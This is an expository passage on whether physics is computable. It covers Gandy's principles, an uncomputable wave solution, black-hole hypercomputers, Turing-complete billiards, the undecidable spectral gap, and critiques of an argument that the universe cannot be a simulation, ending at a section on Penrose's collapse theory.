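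According to *Practical intractability* (2012), Gandy also showed that significantly weakening any of the last three principles, in almost any way, would let machines calculate every function of whole numbers. For example, if one step could depend on a neighbourhood of any size, the machine's rule could be an infinite table listing which programs stop.

The theorem is not in dispute, but its relevance depends on whether real machines satisfy the principles. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) describes them as so general that it is hard to imagine a realisable device that breaks them. In *Physical Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir describe imaginary machines that do. In one example, two machines write on a shared tape, one printing only 1s and the other only 0s. Both follow trivial programs, but the intervals between their steps form an uncomputable pattern,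 so the tape records which computer programs eventually stop. The uncomputability comes entirely from the timing, which they stipulate as a brute fact about an imaginary universe. The example exposes an assumption in Gandy's argument, but it gives no reason to think that a real machine could do this.

Gandy excluded machines that obey Newton's mechanics, because these could contain rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed, which relativity rules out. He also excluded analogue machines, whose quantities vary continuously. This is a more serious gap for studying brains, because neuroscientists describe voltages and chemical concentrations with continuous equations. *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory* (Arrighi and Dowek, 2011) proves a quantum version of the theorem, assuming that a region of limited size holds a limited amount of information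 and that information travels at a limited speed. Quantum theory alone does not guarantee these limits.

In 1969, the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse made the much stronger claim that the universe is a computer. He proposed that it is a grid of cells, somewhat like the Game of Life, and that particles are patterns moving across it. Such a universe would be computable, but a universe can be computable without being a computer, just as a program can calculate the path of a stone even though the stone computes nothing. Copeland and colleagues think that Zuse was wrong. His defenders would have to derive all of known physics from the grid and find evidence that the grid exists. They would also have to say what hardware runs it, and that hardware could not be made of known particles, because those would be products of the computation.

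### A wave that no program can compute

In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found uncomputability in one of the most familiar equations of continuous physics. The wave equation describes sound and light, among other things. In three dimensions, with units in which the wave travels at speed 1, it is

∂²u/∂t² = ∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² + ∂²u/∂z²,

where u is the displacement at each place and time. Suppose that the wave starts at rest with displacement f. The equation then has exactly one solution, so the theory is deterministic. Pour-El and Richards proved that for some computable f the solution is not computable at time 1. A program can calculate f everywhere to any accuracy asked for, but no program can do the same for the displacement one unit of time later. The displacement at a single point can even be an uncomputable number. *On Measurement and Computation* (2011) describes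 a stronger result from 1997, in which the solution is not computable near any point of a chosen region of space and time.

The uncomputability comes from a derivative in the solution formula. The displacement at a point p and time t is

u(p, t) = ∂/∂t [t × A(p, t)],

where A(p, t) is the average of f over the sphere of radius t around p. Boche and Pohl (2022), in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability*, work this out for a round wave, in which f depends only on the distance r from the centre. If f = q(r), the average over the sphere of radius t around the centre is simply q(t), so the displacement at the centre is

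u(0, t) = d/dt [t × q(t)] = q(t) + t × q′(t).

If q is computable but its slope at r = 1 is not, the displacement at the centre at time 1 is uncomputable.

It may seem odd that a computable function can have an uncomputable slope, but an example is not hard to build. Number all programs from 1 upwards. A search can run them all, a few steps at a time, and list the number of each program when it stops. Let a(n) be the nth number on this list, and let q be the sum, over all n, of the ripples

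2<sup>−a(n)</sup> × 2<sup>−n</sup> × sin(2<sup>n</sup>(r − 1)),

with a smooth cut-off that confines them to a shell around r = 1. The nth ripple is never higher than 2<sup>−n</sup>, so a program can calculate q to within a thousandth by adding up the first ten. But the ripples get shorter as fast as they get lower, so they do not get less steep. At r = 1 the nth ripple has slope 2<sup>−a(n)</sup>, and the slope of q is the sum of all these numbers. In binary, the kth digit of this sum is 1 if program k stops and 0 if it never does. Since q itself is zero at r = 1, the sum is also the displacement at the centre at time 1.

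Suppose program 3 stops, but only after the search has listed a billion others. Its ripple is then far too low to notice in the initial wave, yet it raises the displacement at the centre by 1/8. To work out how many ripples to include, a program would have to determine whether program 3 ever stops.

Whether this wave is a counterexample to the bold thesis depends on what it means to know the initial wave to a given accuracy. Pour-El and Richards counted two waves as close if their displacements are close everywhere. By that standard, two waves can start arbitrarily close together and still differ by 1/8 at the centre at time 1. This is worse than chaos for a forecaster who measures only displacement, because a more accurate measurement always extends the forecast for the doubling map, but here no measurement of displacement, however accurate, limits the error at the centre.

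Pour-El and Richards later proved that, for a broad class of linear operations, computable inputs always give computable outputs if and only if the operation is bounded, meaning that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. *Algorithmic Information Theoretic Issues in Quantum Mechanics* applies this theorem to the wave equation. Taking a derivative is not bounded if the size of a change is measured only by displacement.

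Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied in *Is wave propagation computable or can wave computers beat the Turing machine?* (2002) that other measures of closeness remove the problem. If two waves count as close only when both their displacements and their slopes are close, a program can calculate the later displacement from the initial wave. They obtained a similar result for measures based on energy, which the wave equation conserves. By either measure, the initial rippled wave is already uncomputable. The ripple for program 3 has the same slope, and roughly the same energy, wherever it comes in the list, so no program can approximate the initial slopes or energy to a known accuracy. The equation only moves this uncomputability from the slopes into the displacement.

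This reply is strong because energy is a physical quantity, and an experimenter who makes a steep ripple has to supply that energy. The problem also arises only for certain equations. *Complexity Theory for Integrable Functions* (2026) gives the solution for waves in one dimension, which for a wave released from rest is (f(x + t) + f(x − t))/2 and contains no derivative of the initial shape f. Heat flow smooths ripples instead of focusing them, so computable temperatures stay computable. The passive spread of voltage along a nerve fibre follows an equation much like the one for heat, so the result about waves gives no particular reason to expect uncomputability in the brain.

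Probably no one could prepare the rippled wave, either. For a shell with a one-metre radius, the 35th ripple has a wavelength of about 0.2 nanometres, roughly the size of an atom, which is too short for air or water to carry. Light needs no material, but the energy of a photon doubles from each ripple to the next while the energy in the ripples does not grow. Beyond some point, each ripple would have less energy than a single photon.

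Gandy gave a more general argument in *On the impossibility of using analogue machines to calculate non-computable functions* (1993). Suppose an experimenter wants to use an analogue system to find out which of the first thousand programs stop. She has to control or measure some quantity precisely enough to detect the faintest relevant signal, whose strength depends on the longest time any of those programs runs before stopping. She therefore needs an upper limit on that time before she can design the apparatus. But if she knew such a limit, she could run all thousand programs for that long on an ordinary computer and see which had stopped. Amplifying the signal would not help, because the amplification needed depends on the same limit.

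Gandy presented this as a challenge to inventors of such machines rather than as a theorem. Copeland and Shagrir report that the physicist Tien Kieu objected that a machine with a small chance of error could escape Gandy's argument, and that Kieu's own proposed quantum computer would produce the limit as part of its output. Others have criticized Kieu's design in detail, and Copeland and Shagrir consider the general question open.

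Gandy's argument supports the modest thesis, which concerns devices that people could use to compute. It leaves open whether a suitable wave might arise in nature without anyone preparing it, and Copeland and colleagues regard this too as an open question. Calude, Campbell and colleagues, in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, point out that such examples assume that space and physical quantities are truly continuous, which may not be true.

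If such a wave did arise, simulation software could not warn its users. Boche and Pohl prove that no program can determine, from a description of f, whether the displacement at a chosen place and time is computable. Suppose a program stopped exactly when the displacement was computable, and its input was the rippled wave multiplied by a number λ that is zero or positive. The displacement is computable if λ is zero, because there is then no wave, and uncomputable if λ is positive. The program would therefore stop exactly when λ is zero, but no program can confirm that a number is exactly zero by calculating more and more of its digits.

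### A computer outside a rotating black hole

Jack Copeland coined the word "hypercomputer" in the 1990s for any system that computes something no Turing machine can. *Relativistic computation* (Andréka, Madarász and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary example, a computer that performs its first ten steps in 10 minutes, the next ten in 5 minutes, the next ten in 2.5 minutes, and so on. After 20 minutes it has performed infinitely many steps, and its user can see whether the program it was running ever stopped.

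No known physics allows a computer to speed up without limit, but relativity allows clocks to run at different rates, so it might be possible to slow the user's clock instead. The logician István Németi lectured on this idea in 1987. According to *A quantum-information-theoretic complement* (Wüthrich, 2014), David Malament, Itamar Pitowsky and Mark Hogarth had developed related ideas within five years.

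In Pitowsky's thought experiment, a computer user circles the Earth in a spaceship, getting ever closer to the speed of light, so that only a finite time passes for her while a computer on Earth runs forever. The growing acceleration would kill her. She could also never learn that a program runs forever, because no moment in her life comes after all of the computer's steps.

Gravity slows clocks too. Physicists measured the effect in a tower at Harvard University in 1960, and satellite navigation has to correct for it. The effect has no upper limit near a black hole, but the simplest kind, with neither rotation nor electric charge, still doesn't help the user. If she hovers just outside its horizon, the surface from which nothing can return, the force needed to stay there becomes unbearable. If she falls in freely, she hits the singularity at the centre before the computer's later signals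 can reach her.

A rotating black hole has a second horizon inside the first. Its rotation has a repelling effect, similar to centrifugal force, that slows the fall between the two horizons. A charged black hole would also work, but rotating ones are more likely to exist in nature. In *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, Etesi and Németi worked out suitable paths for the computer and the user.

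1. The user and the computer start together outside the hole and agree on a program to test and a coded signal.
2. The computer stays in a stable circular orbit and runs the program. It sends the signal if the program stops, and otherwise sends nothing.
3. The user falls freely through the outer horizon and reaches the inner one after a finite time on her own clock. Any signal the computer sends, at any time in its endless future, reaches her before she crosses the inner horizon.
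4. If she has received the signal by then, the program stops. If she has not, it never stops.

The same method would tell her whether the usual axioms of set theory are consistent, because the computer could search for a contradiction. This wouldn't violate Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because she would infer consistency from the absence of a signal, not from a proof within the system.

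Gandy's theorem does not rule out this machine, even though the computer is an ordinary digital one and its signals travel no faster than light. Copeland and colleagues attribute this to Gandy's assumption that each state follows from the one just before it. If a program never stops, the computer has no last step, so none of its steps comes just before the user's conclusion that the program never stops.

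The machine needs a spacetime that is not deterministic in Laplace's sense. Wüthrich shows that in such a spacetime the state of the whole world at one time can't fix everything that happens at other times. Copeland and colleagues call the machine itself deterministic, because its initial state settles which answer the user gets. But signals from a singularity, which nobody outside could have predicted, might also reach her at the inner horizon. Etesi and Németi therefore have her check any signal she receives by calculating from its arrival time when the computer sent it, then running the program up to that step herself. Penrose's toy universe, by contrast, is both uncomputable and fully deterministic. The machine would not help forecasters outside the hole, because the user can't send the answer back through the outer horizon.

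### Objections to the black-hole computer

The later the computer sends its signal, the more the black hole's gravity compresses it and the more energy it carries when it arrives. The combined energy of regular reports would kill the user, so the computer sends at most one short signal. Etesi and Németi cite calculations suggesting that she could survive this. Because a later signal is also briefer when it arrives, her receiver must be able to detect arbitrarily short signals. This is possible in classical physics, but Etesi and Németi concede that it may be impossible in quantum physics if no interval shorter than the Planck time, about 10<sup>−43</sup> seconds, has any meaning.

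Németi and the physicist Gyula Dávid returned to the signalling problem in *Relativistic Computers and the Turing Barrier* (2006). According to Wüthrich, one of their ideas is to send the computer away from the black hole on a spacecraft, so that its motion stretches the signal by as much as the hole compresses it. He objects that this could require unlimited energy or a suitably placed second black hole.

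Wüthrich considers the most serious obstacle, apart from signalling, to be that the user cannot tell when she has crossed the inner horizon, because nothing marks its location. The sky behind her would go dark as she crossed, but the energy of the light from outside would already have burnt her to death unless that light had faded quickly enough. She also could not confirm by observation that she was in the right kind of spacetime. Without this knowledge, she can't distinguish a signal that will never come from one that has not come yet. She could still learn that a program stops, but she could learn that without making the trip, by waiting for it to stop.

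The inner horizon may also be unstable. In theory, even a slight disturbance from outside grows without limit there and turns the horizon into a singularity. Etesi and Németi respond by citing the physicist Amos Ori, who calculated that this singularity is too weak to harm anyone. In a black hole of ten million solar masses, with a disturbance a million years old, it would distort a traveller by at most one part in 10<sup>55</sup>. In 2017 the mathematicians Mihalis Dafermos and Jonathan Luk proved that if the region outside the hole settles down as physicists expect, spacetime continues past the inner horizon, at least in a weak sense. They did not prove that a traveller would survive.

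*The Computational Status of Physics* (2008) notes that spacetimes of this kind violate Penrose's cosmic censorship hypothesis. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that, under general relativity, realistic matter never produces a region whose contents the past does not determine. If this is true, it rules out this source of the uncomputable physics that Penrose is looking for. Defenders of the machine reply that censorship is not a problem for massive, slowly rotating black holes. That reply is hard to accept for the strong form, because those black holes also have an inner horizon.

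The computer must also run forever, with unlimited memory and energy. If its yearly chance of failure stayed the same, it would almost certainly fail eventually, so it would have to become more reliable as it aged, perhaps by adding spare parts. Wüthrich calls these assumptions unrealistic but accepts them for the sake of argument, because he thinks the known laws of physics do not forbid them.

Quantum theory poses a further problem, because it implies that black holes slowly evaporate. A hole of ten million solar masses would last about 10<sup>88</sup> years. The computer could then tell the user only whether the program stops within that time, which a Turing machine can also work out. Etesi and Németi acknowledge that evaporation may defeat their design. Németi and Dávid suggest feeding the hole matter to keep it from shrinking, but Wüthrich points out that the computer would eventually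 run out of matter unless the accelerating expansion of the universe slows down.

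## Undecidable questions about billiard balls and quantum materials

The rippled wave and the black-hole computer would be physical processes that no program can reproduce. Other systems follow a simple rule that a program can apply step by step, but no program can answer every question about what they do in the long run. One example is a single ball on a billiard table. In 2025 four physicists argued from results of this kind that the universe cannot be a simulation, but the results do not support that conclusion.

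### A billiard table that runs programs

A mechanical system carries out a computation if its positions represent the configurations of a Turing machine and it moves from each position to the one representing the next configuration. Miranda and Ramos (2025), in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, proved that a ball on a flat table with fixed walls can do this for a universal Turing machine. The ball is an idealised point that moves in straight lines without friction and bounces off each wall at the same angle at which it hit.

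A Turing machine's configuration consists of its internal state, the contents of its tape and the position of the square it is reading. The billiard table has one line segment of length 1 for each internal state. The point where the ball crosses the segment, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, encodes the tape's contents and the position of the square being read.

The starting square of the tape is numbered 0, the squares to its right 1, 2, 3 and so on, and those to its left −1, −2, −3 and so on. The tape is encoded as a base-3 number whose digits after the point are the symbols on squares 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, …, with every 1 changed to a 2. A tape with a 1 on squares 0 and 1 and a 0 everywhere else gives 0.202 in base 3, which is 2/3 + 2/27, or 20/27. Because the digit 1 never occurs, there are gaps between the numbers for different tapes, so the walls can act on them differently.

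The position of the reading head determines which part of the segment the ball crosses. If the head is on square 0, Miranda and Ramos shrink the number for the tape into the middle third of the segment. They use the range from 7/9 to 8/9 for square 1 and from 1/9 to 2/9 for square −1, and each square farther out has a range a third as long as the one before. The tape in the example puts the ball at 47/81 when the head is on square 0.

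The walls carry out the program's instructions. When the head moves one square to the right, the ball has to go from 47/81 to 209/243, which is a third of its old position plus 2/3. Two parabolic walls do this. The first reflects a parallel beam of trajectories through its focus, and the second, which has the same focus, makes the beam parallel again. If one parabola is three times the size of the other, the beam comes out three times as wide or a third as wide, depending on which wall it hits first.

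The ball reads a symbol by hitting a zigzag wall. The wall slopes one way above every position where the symbol under the head is 0 and the other way where it is 1, so the ball bounces left for a 0 and right for a 1. Each direction leads into its own corridor, which performs the instruction for that symbol. A slight change in the slope shifts the ball sideways, which rewrites the symbol. For example, erasing the 1 on square 0 moves the ball from 47/81 to 29/81.

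Several instructions may lead to the same internal state, so some corridors have to merge. Billiard motion is reversible, so each path has only one past, and balls from different corridors must never end up on the same path. Miranda and Ramos therefore use reversible Turing machines, in which no two configurations have the same successor. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible machines can compute everything that ordinary ones can.

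If the program stops, the ball reaches the wall at the end of the last corridor and hits it at a right angle. It then retraces its path to the starting wall, hits that at a right angle too, and repeats the trip forever, so its motion is periodic. If the program never stops, the ball never repeats its path, because a reversible machine can only repeat itself by returning to its first configuration, and Miranda and Ramos make sure that no instruction leads back to the initial state.

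The ball's motion is therefore periodic if and only if the program stops. A table built for a universal machine can run any program, and the choice of program affects only where the ball starts. A method that could determine from the starting point whether the motion is periodic would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists. There is also no general method for determining whether the ball will ever enter a given region.

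In 1990 Cristopher Moore suggested that a particle bouncing between suitable walls in three dimensions could act as a universal computer, but he suspected that simpler systems could not. In *Turing Complete Navier-Stokes Steady States via Cosymplectic Geometry* (2025), Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues constructed steady flows of a viscous fluid that simulate a universal Turing machine, though only in specially deformed curved spaces.

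A ball's path on a billiard table could be undecidable even if the ball computed nothing. A designer who somehow knew which programs stop could build a table that sends the ball for each of those programs to the left and every other ball to the right. Where a ball ends up would then be undecidable, but the answers would be built into the shape of the walls. Miranda and Ramos rule this out by requiring an explicit construction in which the ball goes through the program one step at a time. A program must also be able to write down each starting point exactly, as a fraction. Copeland and Shagrir's imaginary pair of machines would fail a test of this kind, because their uncomputable timing is stipulated from outside.

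### What a program can still work out

This undecidability arises even though the ball's starting value is an exact fraction, such as 47/81, and the walls are known. Chaos therefore does not explain it, because chaos limits forecasts when the starting value is not known precisely enough. A computer can calculate the path bounce by bounce and give the ball's position after a million bounces to any accuracy. By following the ball for long enough, it can also find out whether the program on the table stops within a million steps.

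An algorithm cannot always determine whether a billiard ball will ever return to its starting point. It also cannot calculate how long it would have to simulate the ball to be sure, because knowing that limit would settle the question, as in Gandy's argument about analogue machines.

Simulating a system is therefore different from answering every question about it. The bold thesis requires only that a program can simulate a physical system, and the billiard table is consistent with that. The super-bold thesis requires that a program can answer every question about the system, so the table is a counterexample if idealised systems count as physical. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory was already a counterexample, and Miranda and Ramos add that one particle and some fixed walls are enough.

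Copeland and colleagues describe a similar case in quantum mechanics, which Jens Eisert, Markus Müller and Christian Gogolin found in 2012. If someone measures a quantum system repeatedly, no program can determine in general whether some sequence of results is impossible. The corresponding question about classical measurements is decidable. In the quantum question, too, there is no limit on the number of measurements.

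Questions about what real people will do almost always cover a finite period. Even "Will she ever accept the offer?" is limited to her lifetime, so a program that can simulate her and her surroundings can answer it. These theorems give no example of a human decision that such a program would get wrong.

A real billiard table would not have undecidable questions of its own. The slopes of the zigzag wall get narrower very quickly as the head's distance from square 0 increases. For square k to the right, each slope is 3<sup>−(3k+2)</sup> times as wide as the segment. If the segment is a metre long, the slopes for square 7 are about a hundredth of a nanometre wide, roughly a tenth of the width of an atom. A table made of atoms would therefore have a usable tape of about 13 squares. A machine with 13 squares and 100 internal states has about 10.6 million configurations. Within that many steps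 it must stop, run off the tape or start to repeat itself, and an ordinary computer can check which.

Real walls are also slightly soft, pushing the ball back over a short distance instead of at a point. Miranda and Ramos note that as the walls get harder, the ball moves more like an ideal billiard ball, but only over finite periods of time. That is not enough to extend a result about endless motion to soft walls. They also point out that close encounters between planets or stars resemble bounces, and suggest by analogy, without proof, that the long-term stability of planetary systems may raise undecidable questions.

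### The spectral gap

Physicists have more practical interest in whether a material has a spectral gap than in whether a ball on such a strange table ever returns to its starting point. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved that this question about materials is undecidable. The spectral gap is the difference in energy between a quantum system's state of lowest energy, called its ground state, and the next state up. Cubitt and colleagues call a model of a material gapped if it has a single ground state and the gap stays above some fixed positive amount however large the material gets. They call it gapless if, in the limit of infinite size, a continuous range of energies begins at the ground state.

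The gap determines much of how a material behaves at low temperatures. In a gapped material, distant particles are almost uncorrelated. The gap closes when a material changes from one quantum phase to another. Some models are neither gapped nor gapless in these strict senses, but the problem remains undecidable even when the model is guaranteed to be one or the other.

Cubitt and colleagues consider a square grid of particles. Each particle has d possible states and interacts only with its neighbours, by the same rule everywhere. At most three finite tables of numbers therefore describe the model at every size. Their proof encodes a program in these numbers.

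Nothing changes with time in a ground state, so the program cannot run there in the ordinary way. Following an idea of Richard Feynman's, Cubitt and colleagues choose the interactions so that the ground state is a superposition of all the steps of a computation:

(|0⟩|ψ<sub>0</sub>⟩ + |1⟩|ψ<sub>1</sub>⟩ + … + |T − 1⟩|ψ<sub>T−1</sub>⟩)/√T.

Here T is the number of steps, and ψ<sub>t</sub> is the state of the computer at step t. One of the numbers in the tables contains an angle whose binary digits encode the input to a universal Turing machine. The computation first uses a quantum algorithm to read these digits, then runs the machine on them. A different angle gives a different program, so a fixed number of states per particle is enough for infinitely many programs.

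A further interaction adds energy if the computation reaches its halting state. This interaction alone isn't enough, because the energy it adds is shared among all the steps of the computation. In *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) state that the added energy is proportional to 1/T<sup>2</sup> for a computation of T steps, so it shrinks towards zero as the grid grows and the computation gets longer.

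Cubitt and colleagues solve this problem with a pattern of tiles that covers the plane without repeating. The pattern contains squares of every size that is a power of 4, and a copy of the computation runs along one edge of every square. If the program stops after a thousand steps, it stops in every square that has room for a thousand steps. The number of such squares grows in proportion to the area of the grid, so their combined extra energy grows without limit.

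The last step turns this energy into a gap. Cubitt and colleagues couple the grid to a second system that is known to be gapless, and give every particle one spare state. The grid has energy zero when all its particles are in the spare state. If the program stops, the extra energy raises every other state, so the all-spare state is the only ground state and the gap is at least 1, in units where no interaction is stronger than 1. If the program never stops, the continuous energies of the second system extend down to the ground state, leaving no gap. The model is therefore gapped only if the program stops, so a method for telling whether such models are gapped would solve the halting problem.

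This also makes some statements about single models unprovable. Suppose the encoded program searches for a contradiction in set theory and stops if it finds one. If set theory is consistent, the model is gapless. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, set theory cannot then prove that the model is gapless, because the proof would establish set theory's own consistency. Cubitt and colleagues have no evidence that any of the well-known open problems about spectral gaps is unprovable in this way.

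### Finite samples and small imperfections

As with the billiard ball, the undecidable question is about an infinite case, whereas a real piece of material has a finite number of particles. For a grid of any finite size, the possible energies are the eigenvalues of a finite table of numbers, and a program can calculate them to any accuracy. In practice, as with quantum computers, the table soon becomes too large to handle as the grid grows.

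Physicists usually study the infinite case by calculating the gap for larger and larger samples and extrapolating. The theorem shows that no such method can work for every model. If the encoded program runs for a very long time before it stops, the grid looks gapless at every size up to some threshold, where a gap of 1 suddenly appears. No program can calculate this threshold from the interactions. Copeland and colleagues treat the theorem as a possible counterexample to the super-bold thesis, but they consider it debatable whether the model corresponds to any real material.

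They also suggest that the theorem is some evidence that uncomputable activity in the brain could be consistent with current quantum mechanics. The theorem doesn't seem to support this, because a brain is a finite system and the theorem concerns an infinite family of models in the limit of infinite size. Each model carries out an ordinary program, and nothing in the proof implies that any finite part of a model can do something a Turing machine can't.

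Cubitt and colleagues call their models "highly artificial". They did not estimate d, the number of states each particle can have, which would involve large exponentials. They also did not know whether the result would hold if the interactions changed slightly. The problem might be decidable for particles with few states. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (Bausch, Cubitt, Lucia and Perez-Garcia, 2018) extended the result to chains of particles. Many physicists had thought chains were the easy case, partly because one dimension has no room for a non-repeating pattern of tiles. In the chain, the program has the opposite effect, and the material is gapless if the program stops.

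Castilla-Castellano and Lucia have since shown that the undecidability of the chain is extremely fragile. The chain contains marker particles that divide it into segments, each with its own copy of the computation. Each marker raises the chain's energy and each segment lowers it, by amounts that almost cancel. If the program stops, the tiny net reduction means that dividing the chain into many segments lowers its total energy. For a segment of ten particles, the net reduction is at most 2<sup>−1024</sup>, or less than 10<sup>−308</sup>, in the units of that part of the model.

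Now suppose that each marker adds slightly more energy than planned. However small the error, it exceeds the surplus of every segment beyond a certain length. Programs that need longer segments than this before they stop then have the same effect as programs that never stop. A program can therefore determine whether the chain is gapped in a finite amount of time by checking only chains up to that length. No manufacturer could control a real material to 308 decimal places, so this particular chain could not be undecidable in practice.

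It is unclear whether the two-dimensional result is equally fragile, but Castilla-Castellano and Lucia do not expect a comparably simple change to disrupt it, because the pattern of tiles is very rigid. Some questions about these models are decidable. One is whether a single state can minimise every local interaction at once on the same kind of grid. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) shows that a program can answer this for any fixed number of states per particle.

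Another apparent weakness of the earlier proofs was their reliance on the edges of the material. Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026), in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, removed it by studying an infinite system with no edges. They devised an algorithm that, given enough time, produces upper limits on the gap as close to the true value as anyone likes. They also proved that no algorithm can do the same with lower limits. If the gap is zero, the algorithm will eventually rule out a gap of 1, just as running a program that stops will eventually show that it stops. But no general method can confirm every gap that does exist.

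This matters for at least one real question, which is whether the standard model of a kagome magnet has a gap. The atoms in such a magnet form a pattern of triangles and hexagons, and the mineral herbertsmithite comes close to the model. Large simulations in 2011 strongly suggested that the model has a gap, but simulations in 2017 on infinitely long cylinders showed signs that it does not. Xu and colleagues proved that any gap is at most 0.94 times the strength of the interaction between neighbours, which leaves the question open. The disagreement between the simulations shows how misleading finite samples can be, but it is not evidence that the question is undecidable, since there may be a proof that nobody has found yet.

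### An argument against simulated universes

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) draw a much larger conclusion from undecidability in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. They argue that no algorithm could be a complete theory of physics, and that the universe therefore cannot be a computer simulation.

1. General relativity breaks down inside black holes and at the big bang, so space and time must arise from something deeper, which a theory of quantum gravity would describe.
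2. Such a theory would be a formal system, with finitely many axioms and with rules of inference that a program can apply. It would have to be consistent and to contain arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's first theorem, some true statements in the language of the theory have no proof in it. Faizal and colleagues take these to include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
4. A complete theory therefore needs something more than an algorithm. Faizal and colleagues add a "truth predicate", an infinite stock of truths that no program can list, and call the result a Meta-Theory of Everything.
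5. A simulation follows an algorithm, so it would leave out the truths that only the added part supplies. The universe contains these truths, so it is not a simulation.

They support the third and fourth steps with two more theorems, by Alfred Tarski and Gregory Chaitin, and with the Lucas-Penrose argument. They also cite undecidable problems in physics as empirical support for the truth predicate. These include the spectral gap and whether a collection of particles will settle into thermal equilibrium. UBC Okanagan News' *UBCO study debunks the idea that the universe is a computer simulation* (2025) reported the result as a mathematical proof that a simulated universe is impossible.

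The argument is correct that Gödel's theorem rules out an algorithmic theory of everything if such a theory has to settle every mathematical statement it can express. But physicists who look for a theory of everything usually want the fundamental laws, and laws can be complete without settling every question about their consequences. *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026) makes the related point that Gödel's theorem does not prevent anyone from axiomatising an individual physical theory. If one set of axioms cannot prove a statement, another set can, so no single fact is beyond the reach of every theory. The new axioms will leave other statements unproved, however, so this does not give a theory that proves everything.

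### Proving and running

The serious mistake is in the fifth step. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, objects that it confuses what a system of rules can prove with what a computer can do by following them. His counterexample is the Game of Life, the grid of cells that satisfies Gandy's principles. Under one of its four rules, a cell that is on turns off if fewer than two of its neighbours are on.

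Some patterns in the game behave like universal Turing machines, so questions about the game's long-term future, such as whether a given pattern will ever settle down, are undecidable. A formal system that describes the game is also incomplete. Any laptop can simulate the game, although by the reasoning of Faizal and colleagues this should be impossible. The program works out a cell's next state by counting the neighbours that are on, which doesn't require knowing whether the pattern will ever settle down.

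Incompleteness does not affect any single event in the game either. A modest system of arithmetic can prove whether a particular cell is on at step 1,000 by working through the first thousand steps. The statements it may be unable to prove are about all future steps, such as "this pattern will never settle down". If physics is like the game in this respect, a simulation can reproduce every event in the universe even though no theory can prove every true statement about its future. Faizal and colleagues have an argument against the super-bold version of the physical Church-Turing thesis, but they need one against the bold version.

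Redden concludes that a universe would be impossible to simulate only if its next state depended on the answer to an undecidable question. Penrose's toy universe is an example, because each step depends on whether some program ever stops. Redden is right that nobody has shown such a process to be physically realisable, but he gives the Church-Turing thesis as the reason. The original thesis concerns only what human clerks can compute, and the physical versions are what is in dispute. His counterexample refutes the argument of Faizal and colleagues without this claim, but it does not show that the universe is computable, let alone a simulation.

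Readers on an internet forum had made the same objection a month earlier, in a thread where Denkenberger (2025) asked what people thought of the proof (*Universe can't be a simulation?*). One pointed out that the argument applies equally to the Game of Life. Another quoted a critic who asked why every undecidable statement should have a physical counterpart, and why a computer that simulates our universe should be bound by our axioms. The critic also wondered whether the computer could produce a random value whenever it came to an undecidable statement. Here the critic concedes too much to Faizal and colleagues, because a simulation that goes from one state to the next never comes to an undecidable statement.

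The supporting evidence is also weaker than it looks. The spectral gap is undecidable because the models contain ordinary Turing machines, so it is odd to cite it as a sign that nature can do more than a Turing machine. Faizal and colleagues write that an experiment might reveal a property "whose truth value provably eludes every recursive procedure", meaning every program. No single yes-or-no property can do that, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" will give the right answer. The same is true of whether a single program halts. An experiment on a finite sample also cannot reveal whether an infinite one would have a gap.

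They also misstate Chaitin's theorem, which concerns the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of digits. For each formal system, there is a length L such that the system can never prove that a particular string requires a program longer than L. Faizal and colleagues take this to mean that a system cannot decide any statement that is too complex. But if s is a string of a million random digits, the statement "s = s" is about as complex as s, and a system can prove it in one line.

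Faizal and colleagues suggest that one physical process, the collapse of quantum states by gravity, might go beyond any algorithm. They argue that because quantum logic is undecidable, the mechanism of collapse has to lie outside the algorithmic part of quantum mechanics. This repeats the mistake about the Game of Life, where a program can carry out every step of a process whose long-term behaviour is undecidable. To show that collapse is uncomputable, they would need a law of collapse and a proof that no program can follow it.

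## Penrose's theory of quantum collapse and its tests

Long before Faizal and colleagues, Roger Penrose proposed that gravity makes quantum states collapse and that no program can reproduce how they collapse. He bases the first idea on physics and the second mainly on arguments about the human mind. Experiments have ruled out one detailed version of the first idea. Nobody has tested the second, because there is not yet a law describing how such a collapse would work.

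### From the mind to physics

According to Copeland and colleagues, Turing suggested in a 1951 BBC radio lecture that a computer might be unable to simulate a brain because of the brain's quantum-mechanical nature. Penrose later turned this possibility into an argument, which he summarises in his 2012 foreword.

1. Human mathematical understanding is not computation. Penrose bases this on the disputed argument from Gödel's theorem.
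2. Understanding requires awareness, and awareness affects what people do. It could therefore have given our ancestors an advantage in natural selection.
3. Brains produce awareness by the same physical laws that hold everywhere else, so some physical law is uncomputable.
4. The known equations of classical and quantum physics appear to be computable, so the uncomputable law is one that nobody has discovered.
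5. The only large gap in known physics that could matter to a brain is the collapse of the quantum state, so the undiscovered law governs collapse.

Anyone who accepts the first step and thinks the mind is physical will find it hard to avoid concluding that physics is partly uncomputable. Gödel avoided this conclusion by supposing that the brain is a computing machine connected with a spirit. But most logicians reject the first step. The fifth step is also weak, because it works by elimination and assumes that physicists already know where all the relevant gaps are.

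A quantum system can be in a superposition, a state that combines several possible outcomes. Schrödinger's equation implies that a device measuring such a system should end up in a superposition of different readings, but people only ever see one. Textbooks therefore add a second rule, called collapse, by which the state jumps to a single outcome with a certain probability. This leaves a gap in the theory, because they don't specify exactly when collapse replaces the equation. Some physicists keep only the equation and conclude that every outcome happens, each in its own branch of the world. Penrose takes that conclusion as a sign that the equation is only approximately true.

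### Geroch and Hartle on quantum gravity

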